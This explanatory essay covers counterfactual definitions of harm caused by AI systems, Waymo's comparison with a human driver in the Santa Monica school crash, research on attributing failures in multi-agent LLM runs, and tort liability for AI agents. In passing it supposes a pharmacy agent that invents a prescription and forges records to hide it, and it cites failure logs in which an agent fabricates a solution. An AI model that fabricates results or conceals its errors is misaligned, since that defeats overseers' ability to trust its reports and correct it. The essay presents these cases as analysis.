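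Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The system allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control, but his car will hit the other car in 8. The system steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, he would have been injured much more severely. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

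If the default action is to do nothing, Richens and colleagues' definition gives the car's harm to Bob as max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0 and its benefit to him as 0.5.

Suppose that the default in Beckers and colleagues' definition is for Bob to be unhurt, with a utility of 1. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we imagine that the car did nothing but hold fixed the fact that it did not hit the stationary car. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused him to be injured rather than unhurt. H3 fails because doing nothing would really have led to the worse crash. The car therefore harmed Bob, but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

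Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle. Beckers and colleagues represent his view by adding a third option for the car.

| Options for the car | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues, default utility 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the fence or do nothing | No harm, if doing nothing is the default action | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Also alert Bob, who avoids both crashes | Harm of 0.5, if alerting him is the default action | Strict harm |

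Someone who thinks a driver in this emergency could expect a minor injury at best would lower the default utility to 0.5. H1 then fails, and there is no harm in either row.

Part of the dispute between Bob and the manufacturer is about facts. Tests on a driving simulator could show how often people manage to swerve safely in under 8 seconds. Whether the car ought to have offered Bob the chance is a design question, which the tests would help answer but not settle.

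The verdict of harm in the first row depends on a strange possibility in which the car drives straight at a stationary vehicle and doesn't hit it. Rosenberg and Glymour objected to a similar witness in the example of Suzy and Billy, where Billy throws with perfect aim and misses. H3 makes this less of a problem because it concerns what would really have followed, but people who find the witness absurd may prefer to say that the car didn't harm Bob.

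Beckers and colleagues have their own objection to default actions. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action matches the default, so the harm is zero. Yet the treatment clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues can avoid this result by choosing another default. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo when we want to know what harm the medicine did, and comparing a decision with standard clinical practice when we suspect negligence. With a placebo as the default, the reaction counts as harm. Their definition therefore gives a reasonable answer to either question, but a careless user could mistake one answer for the other. An AI developer might do this by reporting that its agent caused no harm, when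 it had shown only that the agent followed standard procedure.

### A competent human in the agent's place

Beckers and colleagues also describe a hospital where an AI system reads brain scans. It is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had read the same scan. The human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says using the system is the best policy, and that we should compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy. Both can be right about the facts, because the family is asking about one patient and the hospital is defending a general practice.

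Even for a single event, we have to decide how much of the machine's situation to give the hypothetical human we compare it with. A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how much this choice can affect the comparison.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report published in March by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the collision. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, and the front right of the car hit her. She fell, then walked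 to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

Within days, Waymo published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*. The company said that the taxi had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

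#### What the human driver inherits

Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, distinguishes avoiding a conflict, for example by slowing down where parked cars block the view, from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. NIEON covers only the second. The simulation gives the human driver the same earlier behaviour as the Waymo car, including its speed. If Waymo used NIEON for Santa Monica, its attentive human was also doing 17 mph when the girl appeared, and the comparison measures only how well each reacted.

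That is a legitimate thing to measure. Scanlon and colleagues simulated both drivers in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo system prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10, even though NIEON is always attentive and no real driver is. But according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo can make the standard stricter by giving the simulated human a faster response time, much like choosing a quicker percentile of the population. "An attentive human" therefore describes a range of drivers, and Waymo did not specify in its post which one would have hit the girl at 14 mph.

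A slower approach would probably have made more difference than a faster reaction. If a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15² = 225, so a car that started braking from that speed at the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl. For the human driver in Waymo's comparison, the reduction is 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver would have stopped in time from about 9.6 mph or less. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, because a slower car covers less ground before the driver reacts. These rough figures assume that the girl appeared when the car was the same distance away.

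Fifteen mph is a natural speed to consider, because the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The limit where the taxi hit her was 25 mph, and the taxi was going well below that. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, so the taxi's speed in the school zone matters too, but the NTSB's preliminary findings do not include it.

#### Which human?

The safety expert Philip Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Riggs, a researcher quoted by KQED, said in Waymo's favour that its cars obey the speed limit in school zones and many humans don't. A driver who came round the corner at 25 or 30 mph would have hit the girl much harder.

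So the taxi did better than an attentive human at the same speed and probably better than many ordinary drivers, but it may have done worse than a careful one. Riggs's comparison uses a statistical norm and Koopman's uses a prescriptive one. The law's "reasonable person", discussed in a later section, is closer to Koopman's driver. All these comparisons assess whether the taxi drove well enough. Whatever their result, the taxi was a cause of the girl's injuries, because she would not have been hurt if it hadn't been there.

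The investigators have concentrated on how the taxi approached the scene. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will examine whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day and the children nearby, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. According to NHTSA, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and from the taxi, later described a queue of cars at a stop sign. Either would have hidden her, but a queue of parents outside a school is predictable, and a driver might reasonably expect a child to get out of one of the cars. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not give a probable cause, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*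 (2026) still listed the case as ongoing in April.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with the Delft University of Technology. Waymo says that ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. Simulating the Santa Monica crash with ReD from the moment the taxi turned the corner would answer Koopman more directly than the 14 mph figure does. Waymo has made the research code available to academics, so outsiders could try this if they had the crash data.

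### The same help from another source

The last candidate is a world in which the agent doesn't help but somebody else does. Suppose a man asks an AI agent how to open a particular lock and uses the answer to burgle a house. The same instructions are on a public website, and he would have looked there next. The developer might say that its agent made no difference.

In one sense this is correct, because the burglary would have happened anyway. But the man never opened the website, so the agent's answer is a cause of the burglary and the website, like the backup assassin, is not.

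Beckers and colleagues give another example, in which a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, whom a rebel group was about to kill anyway. Most people would say that the drone harmed the refugees. If the default action is not bombing, Richens and colleagues' basic definition gives a harm of zero, because the refugees die either way. Richens and colleagues also have a more general definition that follows particular causal paths and can avoid this result, but Beckers and colleagues object that it leaves the choice of paths to whoever builds the model.

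Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the drone strictly harmed the refugees, and the agent strictly harmed the owner of the house. H3 excludes only alternatives that would have led to something worse, and here the alternative would have been just as bad. This seems right, because the agent did not save the homeowner from anything worse, whereas the car that hit the fence spared Bob a worse injury.

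The availability of the instructions elsewhere is still relevant to whether the agent should answer questions about locks in future. Most people who ask have probably lost their keys. If burglars can easily find the instructions elsewhere, refusing would inconvenience many people and protect few houses. A developer can sensibly tell its agent to consider how much its help adds to what is freely available, as long as nobody uses the answer to decide what caused a past burglary.

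The substitute may also be worse than it seems. The website may cover a different model of lock, or the man might have given up after ten minutes of searching. The agent may have corrected his mistakes as he went, which a web page can't do. Researchers could test how much such differences matter by giving some people an agent and others only a search engine, then comparing how many open the lock.

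The argument from substitutes also depends on what we assume everyone else would do. Suppose ten companies offer agents that would all give the man his instructions. Each company can truthfully say that its own refusal would have changed nothing, because he would have gone to one of the other nine. But if all ten had refused, and no website had offered the instructions, he would have had nowhere to go. A company that relies on this argument treats its competitors' conduct as fixed. That is reasonable when the company is deciding alone, but much less so when a regulator is setting a rule for all ten.

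## How do engineers decide which AI agent made a task fail?

Developers often give a task to a team of AI agents. A planner, also called an orchestrator, divides up the work, and other agents browse the web, write code or check results. If the final answer is wrong, an engineer has to find the mistake in a log that may contain more than a hundred messages. Researchers call this failure attribution and have been trying to automate it since 2025. They usually compare the failed run with one in which an agent acted correctly. In this default world the agent does its job properly, rather than doing nothing as in the inaction baselines described earlier, so somebody has to specify what the correct action would have been.

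### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work uses. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step *t* of a failed run. We keep everything before step *t*, replace the mistake with a correct action and let the later steps change in response. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is a decisive error if

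Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

This is a but-for test in which a correct action replaces the actual one. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the cause of the failure.

The earliest-step rule can matter a great deal. Imagine that a user asks a team of agents for a program that adds up the sales for March. The planner tells the coder to "total the recent sales", and the coder takes "recent" to mean the last seven days. The tester runs the program, sees a plausible number and approves it without checking the user's request. Let P, C and T be 1 if the planner, coder and tester make these mistakes, and F be 1 if the task fails. Then

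F = min(P, C, T),

which is the equation for the Kiro outage with a third factor. Correcting any one of the mistakes saves the task.

| Corrected action | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The planner writes "total the sales from 1 to 31 March" | The coder writes the right program |
| The coder asks what "recent" means | The planner explains, and the coder writes the right program |
| The tester compares the program with the user's request | The tester reports the bug, and the coder fixes it |

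All three mistakes are decisive errors, and under the earliest-step rule the planner's mistake is the cause. But the team's instructions might allow the planner to write rough outlines and require the tester to check every program against the original request. In that case, someone who ranks the mistakes by how far each agent departed from its role, as in graded causation, might name the tester based on the same facts.

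The earliest-step rule has the advantage that the order of the steps is easy to check, but it is a less reliable guide to what an engineer should fix. A clearer planner would prevent only the misunderstandings that start with its instructions, while a better tester would also catch bugs unrelated to the planner.

### The Who&When dataset

Zhang and colleagues also published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs on real-world questions. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled, and none is longer than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and the longest has 130 steps.

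Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They divided the logs among themselves and named a responsible agent, a step and a reason for each. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and discussed those until they all agreed. Then they checked one another's work.

The experts' instructions did not quite match the formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the one that had made "the most serious mistake" and then find the first step where that agent went wrong. In the sales example, an expert who thought the tester's mistake was the worst would label the tester, although the planner made the earliest decisive error. The experts also had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. A program that applied the published definition perfectly could therefore give answers that differ from many of the labels.

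The first tests used the language model GPT-4o. Given the whole log at once, it identified the labelled agent 53.5 percent of the time on average. It found the labelled step more often when given the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2 percent of the time.

Later systems have done better. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on failed runs that a program had labelled. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system called CHIEF, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called EMFA. The table gives the percentage of labels that each method matched without seeing the correct answer to the task.

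| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The figures for CHIEF come from Liao and colleagues' comparison. CHIEF's developers report higher ones, including 52.0 percent for finding the step in the assembled teams' runs. On the Magentic-One runs, EMFA found the step in two more of the 58 logs than CHIEF did. Accuracy has improved by much more than that since the first tests, but the best systems still miss the labelled step in about two thirds of the longer runs. EMFA used GPT-4o, and its accuracy fell when Liao and colleagues substituted any of three newer models. Their prompts may suit GPT-4o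 better, but the drop is also a reason to ask how much the labels limit the scores.

### Do the experts agree?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, rechecked the labels for 29 of the Magentic-One runs and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of these, the team had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was at fault. For example, an orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

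GPT-5 also matched the uncertain labels less often. It found the labelled step in 53 percent of the 15 clear cases but only 7 percent of the uncertain ones. The samples are small, but we would expect this gap if many of the uncertain labels were arbitrary.

Some of the early failures occurred simply because GPT-4o gave a step number higher than the number of steps in the log. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added the experts' instructions to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6 to 24 percent.

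A larger study by Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the experts' disagreements instead of resolving them. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs, marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and described the ideal action for each. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2 percent, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement may come from how strict each expert was, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. But in one of the study's examples, the analysts have different default worlds. One expects the team to search the web first, while another thinks starting with code is acceptable, so they find fault with different steps.

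It is a question of fact whether a particular correction would have saved the task, although the answer may only be a probability. But when either approach could have worked, whether the team should have searched the web first depends on norms. Reading the log more carefully would help with the first question but might not settle the second.

In's team argues that language models seemed poor at failure attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they scored models on how well they ranked the steps that experts had marked, all the models did better than chance. That supports the argument, but the study also used newer models than the first tests and combined three answers from each, which may explain some of the difference.

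Other researchers still aim for a single label. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a more recent benchmark, three annotators discussed each run until they all agreed. A unanimous label makes scoring easier, but another group might have chosen a different one.

### Rerunning the task

We can test a proposed correction by making it and running the task again. Ma and colleagues built a system, DoVer, that does this in four steps:

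1. Divide the log into attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. Ask a language model to name a suspect step in each attempt.
3. Have the model write a correction, which is either a better plan or a clearer instruction to another agent.
4. Restore the team to its state just before that step, insert the correction and let the agents continue. Do this three times.

DoVer counts the suspicion as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. Partial progress has its own category, and everything else is inconclusive.

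In 99 attempts at the tasks Ma and colleagues had rechecked, DoVer validated 16 suspicions, partially validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the correction. In one case the model told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool to do so. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved how the agent handled PDFs, and DoVer could then repair three of the inconclusive runs. In those comparisons, the default world contains a more capable agent, so the developer's decision to leave out a tool also becomes a possible cause of the failure.

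A refutation rules out only the correction that was tried, and a different correction at the same step might have worked. In one run, the model's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, and its correction told the agent to open the file. The agent had already opened it, so the correction changed nothing. This is good evidence against the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the agent used the file properly.

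Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, object that changing one step also changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, which can make the results of reruns unstable. Their own system uses language models to predict what an ideal correction would have done, without running it. The uncertainty remains, because the models still have to predict which of the possible continuations would have followed. Repeating the rerun at least shows roughly how much the outcome varies.

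### Inferring the cause from the log

Reruns are expensive and require a system that can return to an earlier state. EMFA needs only the log. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the information that led to it. A language model then works forward and notes where each error began, spread or was corrected. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. It then lists at most four possible causes and asks the model whether a minimal repair to each would have made the task succeed.

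If several repairs would have worked, EMFA uses preset principles about responsibility. These favour holding the step that introduced an error responsible over later steps that carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. In the sales example, EMFA would tend to pick the planner or the coder over the tester, even if the tester had neglected its main duty.

CHIEF contains more detailed norms. For each part of the task, a language model writes down the goal, the evidence an agent should check and the conditions for success. CHIEF then looks for places where the agents departed from this description. If a team gets stuck in a loop because the planner keeps repeating the same command despite error messages, CHIEF holds the planner responsible. If the planner keeps suggesting valid alternatives but another agent keeps failing to carry them out, CHIEF holds that agent responsible. Both rules seem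 reasonable, but they are norms about how agents ought to work together, and developers could choose others.

### Could an early correction rescue almost any run?

In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the actions after a correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this is taken literally, every later agent also acts correctly. Correcting any mistake would then make the run succeed, provided the task was still possible at that point, and the earliest-step rule would always pick the first mistake. Suppose the planner had also misspelled a file name, and the coder noticed and opened the right file. The misspelling would count as the cause of the wrong sales total, even though it didn't affect the total.

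AgenTracer and EMFA avoid this result by letting the later agents respond to the correction as they normally would, including by making mistakes. If we correct only the file name, the coder still totals the wrong sales. CHIEF also does not attribute the failure to errors that a later step corrects.

A correction can still help too much. An ideal planner could describe the program line by line, so that the coder would have little to misunderstand and the tester would have few errors to catch. Compared with that planner, almost any real one would be the cause of the failure. A competent planner is a fairer comparison than one that foresees every mistake, and choosing it is similar to choosing the human driver in the Waymo case. To label its training data, AgenTracer uses a model that knows the correct answer and proposes a correction at each step in turn. It tries to limit the help by asking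 for minimal corrections that don't reveal the complete solution.

Chance can also cause early steps to be wrongly blamed. AgenTracer's labelling program starts with the first step and stops as soon as a rerun succeeds. Suppose a rerun has a 10 percent chance of succeeding even if the correction is irrelevant, because a language model's responses vary. If ten harmless steps come before the real mistake, the program will stop too early about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Requiring two successes out of three reruns would reduce this to about 25 percent.

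The corrections that researchers have tried often fail to rescue a run. In DoVer's tests, the success rate after a correction ranged from 17.6 percent on the harder tasks to 49 percent on a set of maths problems. However, a language model wrote those corrections, and they were far from ideal. When Ma and colleagues gave feedback only after the team had produced its final answer, it rescued none of 26 failed tasks. This suggests that timing matters, but it doesn't show whether a run is easier to rescue at its first step than at its tenth.

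Researchers could test for the bias by adding equally detailed guidance at steps that nobody considers mistaken. If guidance at an early, faultless step makes many failed runs succeed, then a successful correction at that stage is weak evidence that the original action was at fault.

### When no single correction is enough

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, distinguishes failures with a single source, failures that spread along a chain and failures with several causes. A run that fails from several causes can have no decisive error. Suppose the coder totals the wrong month's sales at step 2 and uses the wrong exchange rate at step 5. Either mistake is enough to make the total wrong, just as either the lightning or the match was enough to start the forest fire, so correcting only one doesn't save the task. Under Halpern's modified definition, the two mistakes together are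 the cause, and an engineer could report both.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose one instead. If no single correction repairs the run, they define the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Their system estimates this by correcting the steps in order. Let Sᵢ be the similarity between the right answer and the answer that a language model predicts after steps 1 to *i* have been corrected. The credit for correcting step *i* is

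Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁.

In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a short computer program. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. Correcting either of the first two steps would have helped but not fully repaired the run. Correcting step 12 helped most, so under DCFA the made-up solution is the decisive error. Wang and colleagues add that later agents can look up missing information but have more trouble detecting something invented.

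But the formula's result depends on the order of the mistakes. In the example with two errors, correcting the month at step 2 leaves the total wrong, and then correcting the exchange rate at step 5 makes it right. If only a correct total counts, step 5 gets all the credit and step 2 gets none. If the coder had made the same mistakes in the opposite order, the month would get all the credit. Averaging over both orders would divide the credit equally, which seems fairer when either mistake alone was enough to make the total wrong. Measuring similarity allows partial credit, but a wrong total that looks close to the right one may be no more useful than any other wrong total to the person who asked for it.

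Wang and colleagues intend their system to help people diagnose failures, and they warn against using it to judge accountability automatically. An engineer who fixes the wrong error will probably find out the next time the task runs, but a developer or user blamed for a failure may have no such test to cite.

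## Which defaults does liability law use when an AI system is involved?

Unlike an engineer, who can rerun a task after suspecting the wrong agent, a court deciding who pays for an injury usually has to rely on logs, testimony and expert opinion to work out what would have happened. The law of civil wrongs fixes part of that alternative scenario in advance, mostly by replacing what the defendant did with what the defendant should have done.

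Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to process repeat prescriptions. The agent doubles a customer's dose, nobody at the pharmacy notices, and she becomes seriously ill. She could sue the pharmacy for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, or the agent's developer for supplying a defective product.

### Reasonable care and safer designs

In a negligence claim, the but-for test replaces only the careless part of the defendant's conduct with reasonable care. The relevant default world therefore contains a pharmacy that did the same work carefully, perhaps by having a pharmacist check every changed dose. A world in which the pharmacy was closed is irrelevant, even though the customer would have received no pills, because running a pharmacy is lawful. The pharmacy's carelessness was a cause of the illness if the pharmacist would have spotted the error, but not if the doubled dose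 was still within the usual range and a careful pharmacist would have let it through.

In the 1960s English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a night watchman drank tea that contained arsenic and went to hospital, where the doctor on duty sent him home without examining him. He died a few hours later. The doctor had been negligent, but the hospital was not liable because proper treatment would have come too late to save the watchman.

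Reasonable care often allows a range of choices. A pharmacy could check every changed dose or only a weekly sample, and a court might consider either reasonable, but only the first would have protected the customer. She will argue that the pharmacy should have checked every dose, and the pharmacy will reply that the law required only the sample. The court's decision about what care required also determines the default world with which it compares her illness.

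A claim about a defective design compares the product with another product. In many American states, the claimant has to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The customer might propose an agent that cannot change a dose without a pharmacist's approval. The court then considers what would have happened if the same pharmacy, with the same careless staff, had used that agent. The developer can argue that the staff would have approved the change without reading it. The alternative has to be feasible because otherwise a claimant could simply propose a product that never fails.

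Other courts compare the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect of it. Under this standard, the customer may not need to specify a safer design to show that the agent was defective. She still needs some account of what a sound agent would have done, so that the court can compare her illness with what would have happened otherwise.

### Bad luck and other people's wrongdoing

A defendant can fail both of these comparisons and still not be liable. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, describes a driver who is speeding when a boulder falls on the car without warning and injures a passenger. The boulder would have missed the car if the driver had kept to the speed limit, so the speeding is a but-for cause of the injury. But the law usually doesn't hold the driver liable, because the danger of speeding has nothing to do with falling boulders. Requiring this connection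 goes further than the objection to pointless rules in the festival story, because slowing down would have prevented the injury, while wearing a green cap would have prevented nothing.

Limits of this kind belong to the doctrine of proximate cause, which requires that a harm not be too remote or freakish. In the classic account of the doctrine, their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts use the same ideas about causation as everyone else. People treat normal conditions, such as the oxygen in the air, as background, and look for a cause among abnormal conditions and voluntary human acts. A later event of either kind can break the chain of causation between a defendant's act and the harm. If one person drops a cigarette in some brambles and another deliberately pours petrol on it, the second person's act is the cause of the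 fire.

In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of Anne's spilled petrol and Bob's cigarette, Anne gets a lower grade as a cause than Bob if Bob acted out of malice. Legally, however, she is not a cause at all in this case. Their ranking can't produce that result, because a world in which Anne is careful is more normal than the actual one whatever Bob's motives were. Her negligence therefore always remains a cause to some degree. A court has to answer yes or no, so it needs a rule for converting grades into verdicts.

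In *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the legal theorist Scott Shapiro argue that when a harm required both the defendant's act and a later event, the later event releases the defendant from liability if it was more abnormal than the act. They test this rule on American cases from a standard textbook. The table gives some of their examples.

| What the defendant did | What happened next | Did it release the defendant? |
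|---|---|---|
| A driver carelessly broke a pedestrian's hip | A doctor treated the hip carelessly | No |
| A railway's negligence gave an employee a hernia | A surgeon mixed up two patients and operated on the wrong side | Yes |
| A town left a dangerous hole | Someone carelessly forced a passer-by into it | No |
| A town left a dangerous hole | Someone pushed a passer-by into it on purpose | Yes |
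| A company failed to clean an oil tank | Lightning struck the tank and it exploded | No |

Hart and Honoré had to explain the two doctors without appealing to morality. They said that ordinary negligence isn't fully voluntary, because the person doesn't intend the result, and that gross negligence is so abnormal that it is contrary to human nature. Knobe and Shapiro find both claims forced, because the first doctor was acting voluntarily and serious stupidity is part of human nature. Their own explanation is that the surgeon's mistake was worse than the railway's, while the first doctor's was no worse than the driver's.

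This is simpler, but it doesn't easily explain the lightning case. A lightning strike is far more unusual than a dirty oil tank, so if unusual events count as abnormal, the strike should have released the company from liability. Knobe and Shapiro answer that lightning is not *morally* abnormal, but neither is the falling boulder, which does release the driver. The difference seems to be that oil tanks are cleaned to prevent explosions, while speed limits are not meant to protect people from falling boulders. The American Law Institute's *Restatements*, which summarise American case law, similarly limit liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Knobe and Shapiro think their account leads to the same result, because the risks a reasonable person considers are the normal ones. For example, a driver should leave room in case the car in front brakes suddenly,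 but she doesn't have to bulletproof her own car in case the passengers in front start shooting.

Their rule also needs careful wording. In one formulation, an act is the legal cause only if it is *more* abnormal than everything else that contributed, so two equally careless people would both escape liability. In discussing the cases, they use the more sensible version, in which the defendant stays liable unless something more abnormal intervenes.

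The two accounts treat AI agents differently. Hart and Honoré's first principle applies to voluntary human acts, so an agent's decision to double a dose could not break the chain of causation on that ground, however deliberate it looked. Knobe and Shapiro's rule doesn't require a human. If the agent had done something wildly abnormal, such as inventing a prescription and forging the records to hide it, the pharmacy could argue that this was far more abnormal than its own failure to check. The strength of this argument would depend on what people know about agents. Once a kind of misbehaviour is familiar, a reasonable pharmacy has to plan for it, and that misbehaviour can no longer release anyone from liability.

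### Is it all policy?

Many American legal scholars doubt that ordinary causal thinking decides these cases. Legal realists hold that judges first decide who should pay and then call that person's act the proximate cause.

*Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928) is good evidence for the realists' view. A New York shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old boy. The boy's mother tried to return it, but the shopkeeper refused, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it, and while he and a friend were shooting at a target, a shot blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable because the "active force" he had set in motion had not come to rest. It took this test from the legal scholar Joseph Beale, who had written that a seller is *not* the proximate cause of what a child does with an explosive once it has passed through an adult's hands. The realist Leon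 Green pointed out the inconsistency. The simplest explanation may be that the judges thought a man who sells guns to children should be liable for the harm that results.

Knobe and Shapiro accept that moral judgments influence verdicts about causation, but they distinguish two kinds. A judge first considers whether the defendant's conduct was wrong. That affects whether the judge sees it as the cause, which in turn affects whether the judge thinks the defendant should pay. On the realist view, the last judgment comes first. Three observations support their order:

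- In many states, one member of a family cannot sue another for negligence. If a drunk driver runs over his wife, policy protects him from liability, but no judge would deny that his driving caused her injuries.
- In *Cook v. Minneapolis* (1898), a fire that a railway had negligently started merged with a fire of natural origin, and either would have burned down the building. The court treated the natural fire as the cause. A court that only wanted to make wrongdoers pay would have done the opposite. But people in experiments also see a rule-breaker as less of a cause when either of two factors was enough.
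- When policy does decide a case, courts tend to admit it. New York once limited liability for a careless fire to the first building that burned, and the court explained that unlimited liability would destroy civilised society.

The philosopher Michael Moore, who thinks that causation in law is purely descriptive, objects instead that letting wrongdoing affect causation counts it twice, because a court already considers it when deciding whether the defendant breached a duty. Knobe and Shapiro reply that wrongness doesn't produce the injury but only helps people select one cause from many. Their reply answers the metaphysical objection, but the practical worry remains that a court will hold the same violation against a defendant when deciding both breach and causation.

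*Proximate Cause Decoded* also disputes that proximate cause is incoherent. It divides the doctrine into two, one for cases with several causes and one for cases with several risks, and argues that this makes the results predictable. But predictability is weak evidence against the realists, since judges who shared a consistent policy would be predictable too.

The hardest cases for Knobe and Shapiro are ones where a careless defendant remains liable for someone else's crime. A court held a hotel liable when burglars took jewellery from a safe the hotel had left unlocked, although burglary is worse than forgetting to lock a safe. Knobe and Shapiro tentatively suggest that what counts as normal may depend on what a reasonable person ought to take into account. A hotel safe exists to keep out burglars, so the hotel should have considered burglary.

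In that case, deciding what is normal includes deciding what the defendant had to guard against, which is close to what the realists meant by policy. Courts can rely on long experience of what people expect in cases about hotels and guns. They have much less experience to rely on when they decide what a company should expect from an AI agent, so the realist description may fit the early AI cases better than the old ones.

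### California and the autonomous AI

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule, introduced as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of such a defence succeeding. The closest attempt it described was in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline then refused to pay it. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

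Industry groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI did. The California Legislature amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. Under the final text, defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, and the claimant still has to prove every part of her case.

The pharmacy could therefore not defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to double the dose. It could still argue that the customer would have fallen ill anyway, that the developer was more at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen such a mistake. The last argument is close to the defence that California has banned, because calling an AI autonomous can mean that nobody could have predicted what it did. The ban most plausibly means that an agent's independence cannot break the chain of causation,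 but that the abnormality of its action still might. Courts will have to decide how much the ban still excludes on that reading.

The rule wouldn't prevent a company from blaming a person and denying that the AI was responsible, as Amazon did when it explained the Kiro outage.

### What the EU requires courts to presume

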